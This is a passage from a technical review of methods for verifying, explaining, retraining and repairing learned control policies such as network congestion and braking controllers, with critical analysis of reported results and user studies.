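All the Aurora rankings and the two single-decision counterfactuals depend on someone's choice of inputs. The 2026 tool diffRL, by Zangooei and colleagues, avoids this by covering every state in an operating range. An engineer could use it to check whether Aurora ever lowers its rate less when the send ratio rises. But diffRL replaces the search around a single state instead of repeating it, so it does not show whether Reinfier's importance rankings and counterfactual distances would be as informative for newer controllers as they appear to be for Aurora.

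Verifiers have also improved since the Pensieve study. In the 2026 verification competition, the winning tool settled every property in the benchmark that includes video bit rates. Dethise and colleagues checked different properties, so the verification times are not directly comparable. Still, for networks of this size, verification time may now be a smaller obstacle than writing the right template and choosing realistic inputs.

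## Using the results to retrain or retune a controller

Aurora can raise its sending rate sharply while losing at least half its packets. When a controller has such a fault, the breakpoint shows how far it is from the required behaviour. Yang and colleagues use this distance in Reintrainer, a training program that adjusts the reward according to Reinfier's results. Other methods look for the smallest change to a trained controller that would make it meet a requirement.

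### Reintrainer's loop

The engineer gives Reintrainer one or more properties that the finished controller must satisfy. The program then repeats three stages:

1. Training: the controller acts in a simulator. When it breaks a property, the program subtracts a penalty from its reward, and an ordinary learning algorithm updates the network.
2. Verification: Reinfier checks the properties. If it proves them all and the network has stopped improving, training ends. Otherwise, a breakpoint search measures how far the network is from satisfying them.
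3. Interpretation: Reinfier measures the network's sensitivity at the edges of the region that each property covers, and the program uses the results to set new penalties.

The guarantee comes from the verification stage, so a badly chosen penalty cannot produce a false proof. Such a penalty can still keep the loop from finishing, and Yang and colleagues do not prove that the loop always ends.

When the controller rarely violates a property during training but the verifier still finds that the property can fail, Reintrainer adds a few counterexamples to the stored experience the network learns from.

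### Gap, density and penalty

The gap is the distance between the parameter value a property requires and the network's current breakpoint. Suppose a controller's output should be above 0 for every positive input, but the verifier can prove only that it is above −5. The gap is then |0 − (−5)| = 5. If training moves the breakpoint to −2, the gap falls to 2.

A single bad state can determine the gap. A network that misses the requirement by 5 in one state has a larger gap than one that misses it by 2 in every state.

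The density is a one-sided sensitivity at the edge of the region that the property covers. For the lower edge of feature j, it is

ρ = max |N(x) − N(x_low)|,

where x_low has every feature at its lowest value in the region, and x differs from it only in feature j, by at most ε towards the inside. The upper edge has its own density.

Reintrainer penalises a violation more heavily the deeper the state lies inside the region where an action is forbidden. In Mountain Car, for example, the car must not accelerate to the left when its position is between −0.60 and −0.40 and its velocity is between 0.03 and 0.07. Reintrainer scores each feature from 0 at an edge of its range that it can cross to 1 at the point farthest from any such edge. For position, that point is −0.50 if both edges have the same density. For velocity, it is 0.07, because this is the car's top speed and the velocity can leave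 the range only by falling below 0.03.

The program then combines the scores s into one distance,

√(Σ ρⱼsⱼ²) / Σ ρⱼ.

With all densities set to 1, four violations that Yang and colleagues discuss get these distances:

| Position | Velocity | Position score | Velocity score | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.50 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.56 |
| −0.41 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| −0.59 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
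| −0.50 | 0.07 | 1 | 1 | 0.71 |

Unequal densities shift the middle point towards the more sensitive edge. If the density at −0.60 is three times the density at −0.40, the middle point moves to −0.55. Compared with equal densities, this raises the position score at −0.59 to 0.2 and lowers the score at −0.41 to 0.07.

Yang and colleagues do not mention that distances in the combined formula depend on the overall size of the densities. If all densities are 100 times smaller, every distance becomes ten times larger, so a network that reacts weakly at the edges receives heavier penalties for the same violations. With a single feature and a density of 0, the formula divides 0 by 0. This can happen with the braking controller, whose score does not change between speeds of 1 and 1.5 at a gap of 3. Moving the sum of the densities under the root would remove the dependence on their overall size, but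 the program would still need a rule for when all of them are 0.

The penalty is the product of this distance, a number for the forbidden action (usually fixed) and a weight that depends on the gap. In one experiment the weight was 1/(1 + e^(−gap)), which is 0.99 for a gap of 5, 0.88 for a gap of 2 and 0.5 for a gap of 0. The units of the gap therefore affect the weight too. For tasks with discrete actions, Reintrainer by default measures the gap in the first feature. In Mountain Car that feature is the position and the gap cannot exceed 0.2, so the same function would keep the weight between 0.5 and 0.55, and the gap would have almost no effect on the penalty through the weight.

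### Results on six tasks

Yang and colleagues compared Reintrainer with ordinary training and with Trainify, an earlier tool that divides the states into cells and splits cells further when the verifier finds a counterexample. Besides Mountain Car, the tasks were balancing a pole on a cart (Cartpole), swinging a pendulum upright, steering two small nonlinear systems (B1 and B2) to a target, and keeping a cart on a spring within safe limits (Tora). They trained two network sizes for Tora. The table gives the average reward and standard deviation over 100 episodes, and the training times in the order Reintrainer, Trainify, ordinary training.

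| Task | Hidden units | Reintrainer | Trainify | Ordinary training | Property proven for | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 2 × 256 | −101.9 ± 7.4 | −103.8 ± 13.2 | −103.8 ± 9.4 | Reintrainer only | 878, 443, 197 |
| Cartpole | 2 × 256 | 500 ± 0 | 500 ± 0 | 500 ± 0 | Reintrainer only | 192, 153, 60 |
| Pendulum | 300 + 400 | −132.9 ± 85.8 | −328.9 ± 189.7 | −142.9 ± 86.2 | All three | 809, 5,923, 150 |
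| B1 | 2 × 20 | −119.1 ± 1.0 | −122.0 ± 0 | −122.0 ± 0 | All three | 84, 304, 80 |
| B2 | 2 × 20 | −20.77 ± 0.95 | −23.72 ± 0.69 | −20.85 ± 0.88 | All three | 140, 25, 54 |
| Tora | 3 × 100 | −50 ± 0 | −50 ± 0 | −50 ± 0 | Reintrainer only | 491, 716, 33 |
| Tora | 3 × 200 | −50 ± 0 | −50 ± 0 | −50 ± 0 | Reintrainer only | 751, 797, 48 |

The verification results are the strongest evidence for Reintrainer. All seven networks trained with Reintrainer satisfy their property, compared with only three after ordinary training and the same three after Trainify.

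Yang and colleagues also claim that Reintrainer significantly outperforms both ordinary training and Trainify in reward "in all cases", but in their table all methods tie on Cartpole and on both Tora networks. With 100 episodes per method, Reintrainer leads ordinary training by 1.9 on Mountain Car (standard error about 1.2), 10 on Pendulum (standard error 12) and 0.08 on B2 (standard error 0.13). Only its lead on B1 clearly exceeds the variation between episodes. Its leads over Trainify are clear on Pendulum, B1 and B2. The 100 episodes also seem to come from one trained network per method, so another training run could change the averages.

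Reintrainer added a proven property on four networks with no visible loss of reward. It took longer than ordinary training every time, from 5 percent longer on B1 to more than 15 times as long on the larger Tora network. Trainify needed about half of Reintrainer's time on Mountain Car and less than a fifth on B2, although Yang and colleagues describe it as only slightly faster on three tasks. Reintrainer used fewer simulator steps than Trainify on every task except B2, which would matter if each step took a lot of computation.

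None of this makes the training itself safe. On Pendulum, the controller broke the property 400 times during training with Reintrainer, compared with 68 times during ordinary training. The counts with Reintrainer were also higher on B1 (256 against 160) and B2 (128 against 64). An engineer should therefore run the loop in a simulator before putting the finished controller on a real machine.

### Which part of the penalty helps

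Yang and colleagues trained the Pendulum controller 20 times with each of several versions of the penalty to see what each part contributes. They evaluated every trained network for 100 episodes.

| Penalty | Average reward | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | −146.5 | 7.4 |
| A fixed 2 per violation | −153.7 | 6.9 |
| Sum of unscaled distances to the edges | −152.9 | 10.6 |
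| Scaled distance, all densities set to 1 | −148.6 | 10.4 |
| Scaled distance with measured densities | −151.9 | 9.7 |
| The same, weighted by the gap | −144.8 | 9.6 |

Adding the measured densities lowered the reward by 3.3, but this drop is about as large as its standard error, so it may be due to chance. Yang and colleagues suspect the reward fell because the network starts learning only after 10,000 steps and is already good after 17,000, so densities measured early on describe an untrained network. They suggest switching density off when training is this short.

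Weighting by the gap raised the reward by 7.1, a little more than twice the standard error. But they tested this only in combination with the densities, so the table does not show whether weighting by the gap alone, with all densities set to 1, would have done even better. The weight also never exceeds 1 and falls to 0.5 when the property holds, so part of the improvement may come from a smaller penalty, which a run with every penalty halved would test.

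The complete method's lead over ordinary training is 1.7, with a standard error of 2.7. Ordinary training already produced a network that satisfied the property on this task, so the experiment can show any reward lost to the penalties but not how much they help with a property that is hard to satisfy.

### Does the penalty change the best policy?

Yang and colleagues argue that their penalty leaves the optimal policy unchanged. They rely on a theorem by Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) about adding a term of the form

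γψ(s′) − ψ(s)

to the reward for each step from state s to state s′. Here ψ is any fixed function of the state and γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count less. Over a whole run, each state's ψ enters once with a plus and once with a minus, and the two cancel. Only the starting state's term remains. The controller cannot influence that term, so the best policy stays the same.

Reintrainer's penalty does not have this form for properties about a single decision. In the Pendulum experiment, the program added the penalty to the reward, and nothing cancelled it later. Suppose one policy earns 10 but breaks the property three times, and another earns 5 and never breaks it. A fixed penalty of 2 per violation lowers the first policy's total to 4, so the second becomes the better one.

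For properties that span several steps, Reintrainer also adjusts the rewards of the steps that led to a violation. When the controller has to reach a target, the adjustment at step t is

F̃ₜ = λFₜ₊₁ − Fₜ + μF̃ₜ₊₁,

where Fₜ is the penalty at step t, written as a negative number, and λ and μ are discount factors. The first two terms match the theorem if λ equals γ. The proof drops the third on the grounds that μ is usually small.

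A short run shows the effect of that term. With λ = γ = 1 and μ = 0.5, the run passes through one bad state, with a penalty of −1, between two good ones. Leaving the bad state gives an adjustment of +1. Entering it gives −1 plus half of the adjustment for leaving, or −0.5. The adjustments add up to +0.5, so the run's total reward is higher than that of a run that avoids the bad state. With μ = 0.1, the unwanted bonus is still 0.1.

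The proof also assumes a fixed gap weight, which holds only within one pass through the loop. The weight and the densities change at the next pass, and so does ψ. The learning algorithms in these experiments reuse stored experience, so rewards calculated with old penalties can mix with new ones unless the program recalculates the old rewards.

Even a complete proof that the penalty leaves the optimum unchanged would be a problem for the method when every optimal policy breaks the property. No controller can then be both optimal and safe, so the penalty is useful only if it does change the optimum. Reintrainer could meet both aims on tasks such as Cartpole because some policies there earn the maximum reward and also satisfy the property.

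### Counterfactuals in the controller's settings

A counterfactual search can also keep the situation fixed and change the controller. At a gap of 3 and a speed of 1, the braking controller would brake if its weight on speed were just above 4 instead of 2. This also halves the speed above which it brakes at every other gap. Unlike a counterfactual state, which describes one situation, a new setting affects all of them, so the engineer has to judge it by its effect on the closed loop.

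*Sample-Efficient Counterfactual Tuning for Compressor Pressure Control* (Guerrero, González and Rojas, 2025) describes a search for the smallest change in settings that makes a failing pressure controller meet its requirements. It uses PID controllers, which respond to the current error, the accumulated error and the rate at which the error changes. Their four settings are a gain for each of these three terms and a smoothing setting for the measured rate. These controllers are not learned, but the search requires only a pass or fail result for each set of values tested.

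Tests on a compressor are expensive and can be dangerous, because too high a pressure can reverse the flow and damage the blades. The search therefore tries to use as few as possible:

1. It estimates the settings of earlier controllers from the plant's records and labels each one "pass" or "fail". To pass, a controller must respond to a change in target pressure with a rise time of at most 20 seconds, settle within 50 seconds, overshoot by at most 20 percent and end within 0.01 of the target.
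2. It fits a Gaussian process classifier to these labels. This statistical model estimates the probability that any new setting will pass and how uncertain the estimate is. The estimated boundary lies where the probability is 0.5.
3. It gives each candidate a cost, which is lower for settings close to the current ones, close to the boundary and different in few gains. It picks the candidate with the largest expected improvement over the lowest cost so far. An uncertain candidate can win because its cost may turn out to be much lower.
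4. It runs a short test with that candidate, adds the result to the data and fits the model again.

The search stays in a trust region, which excludes settings too unlike those in the data. It gives more weight to the distance from the boundary as it goes on, and finally chooses the setting near the boundary that is closest to the original.

Guerrero and colleagues tested this in simulation. They used data from 30 earlier controllers and started 100 runs from each of three failing controllers. Every run found settings that passed. With four settings to tune, the runs needed 12, 12 and 18 new tests on average. With two linked controllers and eight settings, they needed 15, 17 and 18. In one of these cases, the settling time fell from 66 seconds to 21.

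That last result is well within the limit of 50 seconds, so a smaller change might have passed too. This method gives no lower bound on the distance, unlike a verifier's search for a counterfactual state. But a controller whose result is close to the boundary may fail again if the plant changes slightly.

The distance also ignores units, so the search counts equal numerical changes to two settings as equally large. For the first failing controller, the main gain rose from 3.864 by 0.033 on average, less than 1 percent. The smoothing setting rose from 0.015 by the same amount, which more than triples it.

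### A stability check before each test

A candidate that the classifier rates as promising can still make the loop unstable, so that deviations grow instead of fading. *UQ-ACE* (Guerrero, González and Rojas, 2026) adds a check before each test. It uses the recorded runs to estimate how the plant responds, with equations built from a few simple terms. Because this estimate is uncertain, it draws 1,000 plausible versions of the plant instead of choosing one.

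The program then combines the candidate with a linear approximation of each version and calculates the factor by which deviations grow or shrink per step in the long run. Deviations fade if the factor is below 1. The candidate gets a real test only if the factor is below 1 by a set margin in at least 97 percent of the versions. Each test improves the classifier and the plant model.

| Measurements available | Tests without the check | Tests with the check | Unstable tests per run without | Unstable tests per run with |
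|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow and pressure | 34, 30, 32 | 20, 21, 19 | 0.37, 0.42, 0.22 | 0 |
| Pressure only | 12, 12, 18 | 10, 12, 17 | 0 | 0 |

The three numbers in a cell are averages over 100 simulated runs from three failing controllers. With both measurements, the older method caused about 100 unstable tests in 9,600, and the check prevented them all. The check also reduced the number of tests by more than a third. The success rate was 98 to 100 percent with the check and 95 to 97 percent without it.

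The results with pressure only are harder to compare. The 2026 study allows 80 seconds for settling and 25 percent overshoot, both more than the 2025 study allows, yet its figures for the older method match the 2025 results almost exactly. If Guerrero and colleagues copied those figures, the new method was judged by looser limits than the older one, and its lead of at most two tests means little. For two of the three starting controllers, the average changes in the gain on accumulated error are also nearly the same size in both studies but have opposite signs. An engineer would need to know which sign is right before using either result to retune a controller.

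The probability of stability depends heavily on the assumptions behind the plant model. For one retuned controller, Guerrero and colleagues obtained 0.60 under one standard assumption about which terms matter and 0.23 under another, from the same data. Both values are below the 0.97 threshold, so the check would have rejected this controller either way, but the choice of assumption could change the result for a controller closer to that threshold. They used the first assumption in the main experiments, partly because it took 1.8 minutes instead of 67.

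A controller with a low probability of stability is not always unstable. The failing controller in this example had a probability of 0 because its deviations, with a typical factor of 0.9993, fade too slowly for the required margin.

So far the method has tuned at most eight settings. A neural network has thousands of weights, and a small change in many of them would be hard to interpret. Guerrero and colleagues leave nonlinear controllers to future work.

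### Repairing part of the input-output map

*Causal Repair of Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Lu, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for changing what a controller does in certain states without changing its weights. The method searches for a minimal set of input-output pairs whose replacement would have prevented a particular failure, and treats the original pairs as the cause of that failure.

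On the braking controller's drive with delayed brakes, changing the decision to "brake" at a gap of either 2 or 3 would have prevented the crash. Either change alone is a minimal repair, so the failure has more than one possible cause in this sense.

The method first divides the inputs and outputs into cells and turns the controller into a table with one output cell for each input cell. It makes the cells smaller until the table fails in the simulator just as the controller did. Next it tries random tables until one succeeds. Finally, it moves the entries of that table step by step towards those of the original table, keeping each step that does not bring the failure back. The entries that still differ from the original form the repair.

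Lu and colleagues tested this on a Mountain Car controller that did not get the car to its goal within 110 steps. The table divided position into 18 intervals and velocity into 14, which gave 252 input cells, and it had 20 output cells. After the repair, the car reached the goal in time, but the repair changed 153 of the 252 entries.

Changing 153 entries is too many for a minimal repair. The car can visit at most 110 cells in 110 steps, so at least 43 of the changes cannot have affected the repaired run. An engineer can undo these changes by recording which cells the car visits and restoring the original entries in all the others.

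Even among the visited cells, undoing changes one at a time does not guarantee a minimal set, because undoing either of two changes might bring the failure back while undoing both might not. The abductive explanations of Ignatiev and colleagues avoid this problem because their guarantee still holds when more features are held fixed. In a closed loop, however, changing one decision can make another change harmful or unnecessary.

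The random search is also weak evidence when it finds nothing. After 3,838 failed tables, Lu and colleagues can say with 95 percent confidence that at most 0.1 percent of all tables would succeed. But the Mountain Car example has 20²⁵² possible tables, or about 10³²⁸, so as many as about 10³²⁵ could still succeed. They acknowledge this limit, which means a failed search cannot show that the controller is not at fault.

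The simulator uses most of the computation. Moving one successful table back towards the original took about 9,150 seconds step by step and 4,970 seconds with bisection.

The repair applies to one starting state, with the car at rest at −0.5, and Lu and colleagues warn that the repaired controller may fail from others. Before using it, an engineer would have to test a range of starting positions, or write the requirement as a property and have a verifier check it over the whole range.

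## When a correct explanation misleads

An engineer can draw the wrong conclusion even from exact breakpoints, because a breakpoint describes only how the network responds to certain inputs. It doesn't show whether the system ever produces those inputs, what happens after the decision changes, or why the network responds as it does. These limits remain even when the search misses no breakpoints, the verifier finishes in time, and the ranking doesn't change with the units.

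### Features that change together

At a gap of 3 and a closing speed of 1, the braking controller's breakpoint for speed is 2. The search for this value holds the gap at 3, but on a road the gap shrinks faster at higher speeds. At a speed of 1.2, the controller doesn't brake at first. One second later the gap is 1.8, where the controller brakes at any speed above 1.1. The car therefore brakes a second earlier than it would have at a speed of 1.

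To find the smallest speed that has this effect, the engineer can substitute the new gap, 3 − v, for d in the boundary v = 0.75d − 0.25. This gives 1.75v = 2, so any speed above 1.143 makes the braking start earlier. Someone told that the speed must rise by 1 would overestimate the necessary change sevenfold.

Both numbers are correct, but they apply to different situations. If the speed sensor briefly reads too high, the gap stays the same, and the reading has to pass 2 before the controller brakes. If the car really is faster, 1.143 applies.

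The timing of the loop matters too. At a speed of 1, the breakpoint for the gap is 1.667, but the controller reads gaps of 3, 2 and 1 on this drive, so it doesn't brake until the gap is 1.

Pensieve's inputs are linked in a similar way. A four-second chunk at 750 kbps contains about 3,000 kilobits, so it takes 2.5 seconds to download at a throughput of 1,200 kbps. If a search changes the latest throughput but not the download time, it describes an impossible download. The search is still a fair test of how Pensieve responds to an attacker who forges one measurement. More generally, *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2021) notes in a footnote that anyone who wants to set variables to arbitrary values should choose logically independent ones.

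Some patterns involve several features at once, so no single threshold describes them. In *Toward Trustworthy Learning-Enabled Systems with Concept-Based Explanations*, Patel, Han and colleagues (2024) give the example of volatile throughput, which can be detected only by comparing measurements from different moments. They explain a video controller through 16 concepts, such as "rapidly depleting buffer". A weighted sum of these concepts matched the controller's choices 98 percent of the time, compared with 94 percent for a decision tree. However, a language model wrote the descriptions that link states to concepts, so the match doesn't prove that a buffer labelled "rapidly depleting" was depleting rapidly.

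### Limiting the search to possible states

How strictly the precondition should exclude impossible states depends on whether the engineer wants a proof or a counterfactual. A proof that the decision stays the same is valid for the real system if the searched set contains every state that can occur, even if it also contains impossible ones. A counterfactual state is useful only if it can occur, so when searching for one, it is better to leave out some possible states than to include impossible ones.

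Physical constraints are safe to use in proofs because they exclude only impossible states. But many verifiers accept only linear constraints, and the rule that throughput multiplied by download time equals chunk size is not linear. For example, a chunk of 3,000 kilobits might take between 2 and 3 seconds to download. Setting separate ranges for throughput and download time would allow any throughput from 1,000 to 1,500 kbps at each download time. Two straight lines, one above the curve of possible downloads and one below it, reduce this to a band at most 60 kbps wide. A proof for the band covers every real download, but a counterexample may lie slightly off the curve and so describe an impossible download.

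*Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2021) describes two ways to find counterfactuals for controllers that play Atari games. One stores 25 million steps of play and looks up the most similar recorded state in which the controller acted differently. That state did occur in play, but it is sometimes quite different from the original. The other method generates a new picture that stays close to the original but may show an impossible game state. One generated picture showed two submarines, although no training picture had more than one.

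Generated pictures may also fail to change the decision. Pictures from the generator in *GANterfactual-RL* (2023) led to the intended action in 46 to 70 percent of cases, depending on the controller, compared with 17 to 28 percent for the earlier generator. Even the pictures that succeed don't give a lower bound on how much the input must change to alter the decision.

The third option is to compute which states the closed loop can reach. *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Gross, Betten and Spieker, 2025) does this for a taxi with limited fuel. The program starts from the first state, gets the controller's action, adds every state that could follow, and repeats this for each new state. Even when the taxi could take any action that at least one of five controllers would choose, it could reach only 6,209 of 72,064 states. A counterfactual search over all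 the states could therefore return one that never occurs.

This gives an exact set, but it requires a finite model of the taxi's world that includes every random event. For continuous systems, reachability tools usually compute a set that is somewhat too large. This is safe for proofs but can leave impossible counterfactuals in the search. Any such set also depends on the starting states and the task, so a proof may no longer hold if either changes.

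### Whether a changed decision matters

Braking at a gap of 2 instead of 1 prevents a crash if the car's brakes act after a delay, but both decisions are safe if the brakes act at once. The network and its breakpoints are the same in both cases, so they cannot show which changes in decision are dangerous.

A simple model shows what else the engineer needs to know. Compare a disturbed run with an undisturbed one, and let eₜ be the difference between their states at step t. Suppose

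eₜ₊₁ = k·eₜ + δ,

where δ is the effect of the altered output at each step, and k is the factor by which the closed loop multiplies an existing difference.

If a single decision changes and k is 0.5, later actions reduce the resulting difference to a thousandth of its size in ten steps. But if an error of δ = 0.01 recurs at every step, the difference settles at 0.02 with k = 0.5. After 100 steps, it reaches 1 with k = 1 and 26 with k = 1.05. In all three cases, a tolerance of 0.05 on the output would have counted the decision as unchanged at every step.

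Neither sensitivity nor the robustness radius contains k, because k depends on the system as well as the controller. The fuzzy rules fitted to a pendulum controller showed the same mismatch between single decisions and the closed loop.

One remedy is to compare whole runs. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists six works that compare a controller's sequence of actions with an alternative sequence, and most of them compare the rewards. Kim and colleagues hold an alternative action for a chosen period because a sustained change can have effects that a single altered action does not.

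### Explaining a decision by its predicted rewards

*CrystalBox* (Patel, Abdu Jyothi and Narodytska, 2024) explains a controller's decision by its likely consequences. The paper starts with two similar moments in a video stream. The controller chose medium quality at one and high quality at the other. LIME ranked the same features highest for both choices at both moments: recent download times, chunk sizes and the buffer. This doesn't help an operator understand why the choices differed.

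CrystalBox instead splits the expected future reward into its parts:

Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a).

Here Q_c is the expected total of one part of the reward, such as the penalty for stalled playback, if the controller takes action a in state s and then continues as usual. Later rewards count less toward this total. At the first moment, CrystalBox predicted that high quality would cause stalling. At the second, it predicted no stalling penalty, so high quality was the better choice.

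These totals depend on future network conditions, which nobody knows when the controller acts. Patel and colleagues therefore replay recorded conditions, let the unchanged controller act in them, and train a second network to predict the totals. Some replays begin with an action that the controller would not normally take, so the predictor also learns about alternatives.

CrystalBox tested its predictor on Aurora and on maguro, a video controller, using recordings that the predictor had not seen. Its predictions had lower errors than simulating a sample of possible futures for each question. This held for every part of the reward, for both controllers, and for both chosen and alternative actions. CrystalBox also answered in under 10 milliseconds, while sampling took 50 to 250 milliseconds.

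This is fast enough for live warnings. On video streaming, CrystalBox detected most long stalls in advance, while the sampling methods missed all of them. The sampling methods were better at detecting large changes in quality, but they raised more false alarms.

The comparison with LIME is weaker evidence about breakpoints. Patel and colleagues suspect that other feature-based explanations would fail in the same way, but they did not test this. A breakpoint search could show how far the buffer would have to fall at the second moment before the controller chose medium quality, but not that the buffer mattered because of stalling.

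The two methods work well together. A controller that always chose the action with the highest expected reward would switch between two actions where their expected total rewards were equal. If these totals change gradually, a wrong choice near such a breakpoint loses little reward. An engineer can therefore find a breakpoint and compare the predicted rewards of the two actions there. A large difference suggests that the controller switches in the wrong place or that the prediction is wrong. CrystalBox gives no guarantee that would let the engineer determine which.

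### What controlled experiments add

A prediction of future rewards still doesn't identify what the controller relies on. To find out, Déletang and colleagues change one thing in a simulated run and watch what the controller does next. The table shows three of their six cases, with probabilities estimated from 1,000 runs.

| Test | Controller | Success in ordinary runs | Success after the change |
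|---|---|---|---|
| Move the reward to the other side of a maze | Trained with floor type and reward side linked | 0.996 | 0.536 |
| | Trained with all combinations | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| Push the controller to the opposite wall | No internal memory | 0.990 | 0.107 |
| | Internal memory | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| Move the reward to the north of a room | Trained with rewards in the south | 0.965 | 0.230 |
| | Trained with rewards everywhere | 0.988 | 0.985 |

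In the first test, both controllers find the reward in ordinary runs, so we cannot tell them apart by observation alone. Moving the reward shows that one of them follows the floor instead. A breakpoint search would also show this if the engineer lets the floor and the reward vary separately, because the search sets inputs directly too.

The second test is harder to replace with queries to the network. A cue at the start of a corridor shows which way to turn at the end. The controller without memory moves to one wall after seeing the cue, then follows that wall. A query at the end of the corridor would correctly show that the controller's turn depends on its position, but only an intervention during the run reveals that its position preserves the information from the cue.

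Someone still has to suspect that the floor or the wall matters before testing it. Déletang and colleagues describe this step as labour-intensive and see no clear way to automate it for larger problems. Their tests used small grid worlds and controllers with known differences in training, so the right hypothesis was easy to find.

### What produced the behaviour

None of this shows what the network computes internally. The braking controller's first term, max(0, 2v − d), could equally be implemented as 2 · max(0, v − 0.5d). The two versions have different weights but the same breakpoints and the same output for every input. An engineer has to inspect a network's weights to find out which version it contains. Déletang and colleagues note that their explanations likewise refer to simplified concepts and not to the activity of individual units.

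Finding out why training produced a behaviour requires comparing training runs. The maze test allows this because its two controllers learned from different mazes. The result fits the explanation that the first controller learned to follow the floor because the floor was linked to reward. There was only one controller of each kind, so chance differences in training could still explain the result, but the effect is large and in the expected direction.

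Patel and colleagues made such a comparison for rewards. A video controller lowered the bit rate even when conditions looked good, and they used CrystalBox to trace most of these drops to the penalty for stalling. The drops were less frequent when that penalty had a weight of 25 or 10 instead of 100. A breakpoint could have shown where the controller lowered the bit rate, but not that the reward's weights caused the drops.

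### Explanations of retrained controllers

Retraining can produce a controller that makes the same decisions through a different internal computation. Suppose a second braking controller computes N = 2v − 1.5d + 0.5 in every state. At gaps of 1 or more, it brakes in the same states as the original. The table compares the two controllers at a gap of 3 and a speed of 1.

| Measure | Original: speed, gap | Second controller: speed, gap |
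|---|---|---|
| Robustness radius | 1, 1.333 | 1, 1.333 |
| Gradient | 0, −0.5 | 2, −1.5 |
| Sensitivity to a perturbation of 0.5 | 0, 0.25 | 1, 0.75 |

The radii agree because they depend only on the decisions. Gradient and sensitivity depend on the score, so they rank the gap first for one controller and speed first for the other. Below a gap of 1, the decisions also differ. For example, at a gap of 0.5 and a speed of 0.2, only the second controller brakes.

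Gross and colleagues found the same pattern in trained networks. They trained 100 controllers to imitate the same optimal taxi driver, varying only the random seed. Of these, 82 completed five jobs with certainty and behaved identically in every state they could reach. But their gradient rankings of the ten features differed. Only 21 of the 82 shared a ranking with another controller, and those 21 had nine distinct rankings among them.

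The rankings differ less than these numbers suggest. All 21 have the same five features at the top, and much of the variation is among the features at the bottom. A bigger problem is that the top feature in all 21 is a flag for whether the run has ended. This flag presumably stays off while the taxi still has decisions to make, so it doesn't change in use.

Gross and colleagues did not compare breakpoints, but if two controllers agree in every reachable state, any breakpoint search limited to those states must give the same answer for both. This guarantee holds only while the task stays the same. When Gross and colleagues raised the number of jobs from five to seven, five controllers that had behaved identically succeeded with probabilities of 0, 1, 0, 0.18 and 0.94. An engineer who had examined only the states reachable in the original task could not have foreseen these differences.

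The 82 controllers are also an unusually favourable case, because they learned by imitation and behave identically. Controllers trained separately by reinforcement learning can earn equal rewards while making different decisions. Their breakpoints will then differ too, and each set can be correct for its own controller.

### Studies with people

An explanation has to help somebody, as well as being accurate and relevant. In *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Gyevnar and Towers (2025) complain that researchers in this field often don't test their explanations on people, or only ask people for their opinions. They call for tests of what people can do with an explanation, such as finding a fault.

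The 2021 study of Atari controllers asked sixty people who were not experts in machine learning to find which of two Space Invaders controllers was faulty. The faulty one could not see its own ship but scored about as well as the other. Half the participants saw generated counterfactuals and half saw the nearest recorded ones. According to *GANterfactual-RL*, the generated ones were useful for telling the two controllers apart.

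*GANterfactual-RL* reports its own experiment with three Pac-Man controllers trained on different rewards. Participants had to identify the objects that mattered most to each controller. On a scale from 0 to 3, they scored an average of 0.8 without counterfactuals, 1.18 with counterfactuals from the earlier generator and 1.65 with counterfactuals from the new one.

The analysis covered 81 of 90 participants. It kept all 30 people who received no counterfactuals, but only 23 of the 30 who received the new counterfactuals. One reason for exclusion was never looking at the counterfactuals, which could not apply to the group that received none. Removing inattentive people from only some groups may have exaggerated the benefit.

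Better understanding did not lead to better-placed trust. When participants chose a controller to play for them, either to score points or to survive, the groups did about equally well. The counterfactuals also did not make people more satisfied, and those who saw the earlier generator's pictures were less satisfied than people who saw none.

Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) found larger benefits in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*. Their 70 participants watched a simulated robot fail to make coffee after someone had moved, blocked or removed an object. Of these, 37 also saw pictures of the state in which the robot would have taken the right action. They identified the cause in 65 percent of cases, compared with 27 percent for the other 33 participants and the 6 percent expected from random guessing. Both groups took about the same time.

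The task suited the explanation unusually well. Singh and colleagues had deliberately trained the robot on one fixed layout, so the pictures tended to show that layout, and comparing them with the actual scene nearly revealed the answer. Pictures from a controller trained on many layouts might not show an expected layout as clearly.

Participants who saw the pictures also reported more trust and less mental effort. But the robot had failed in all four scenarios, so more trust was not necessarily appropriate. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025), explanations also led people to overestimate how well they could work out which goal a controller was pursuing, and their confidence was only weakly related to their accuracy.

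Other recent studies are smaller or measure something else. *From Facts to Foils* (2025) asked 17 people, recruited through personal contacts, whether they preferred counterfactual or causal explanations of a smart environment. Their preferences don't show that either kind improves decisions. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025), 29 people predicted a controller's next move, first without explanations and then with them. Prediction is a useful skill to measure, but practice could account for part of any improvement.

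A search for studies from 2025 and 2026 found none that tests breakpoint explanations with control engineers. The most similar task is in *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025), where 13 graduate students looked for the event that makes a simulated driver change its behaviour. Eight used one tool and five used another, and these groups are too small for a reliable comparison.

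A direct test would give engineers a breakpoint and ask them to predict the controller's decisions on both sides of it. For example, they could be told that Aurora lowers its rate in every tested case once the send ratio passes 50.11, then asked what it does at a ratio of 10. The correct answer is that they can't tell from the breakpoint. Yang and colleagues misread one of their own breakpoints in this way, so engineers who did not design the search may well do the same.
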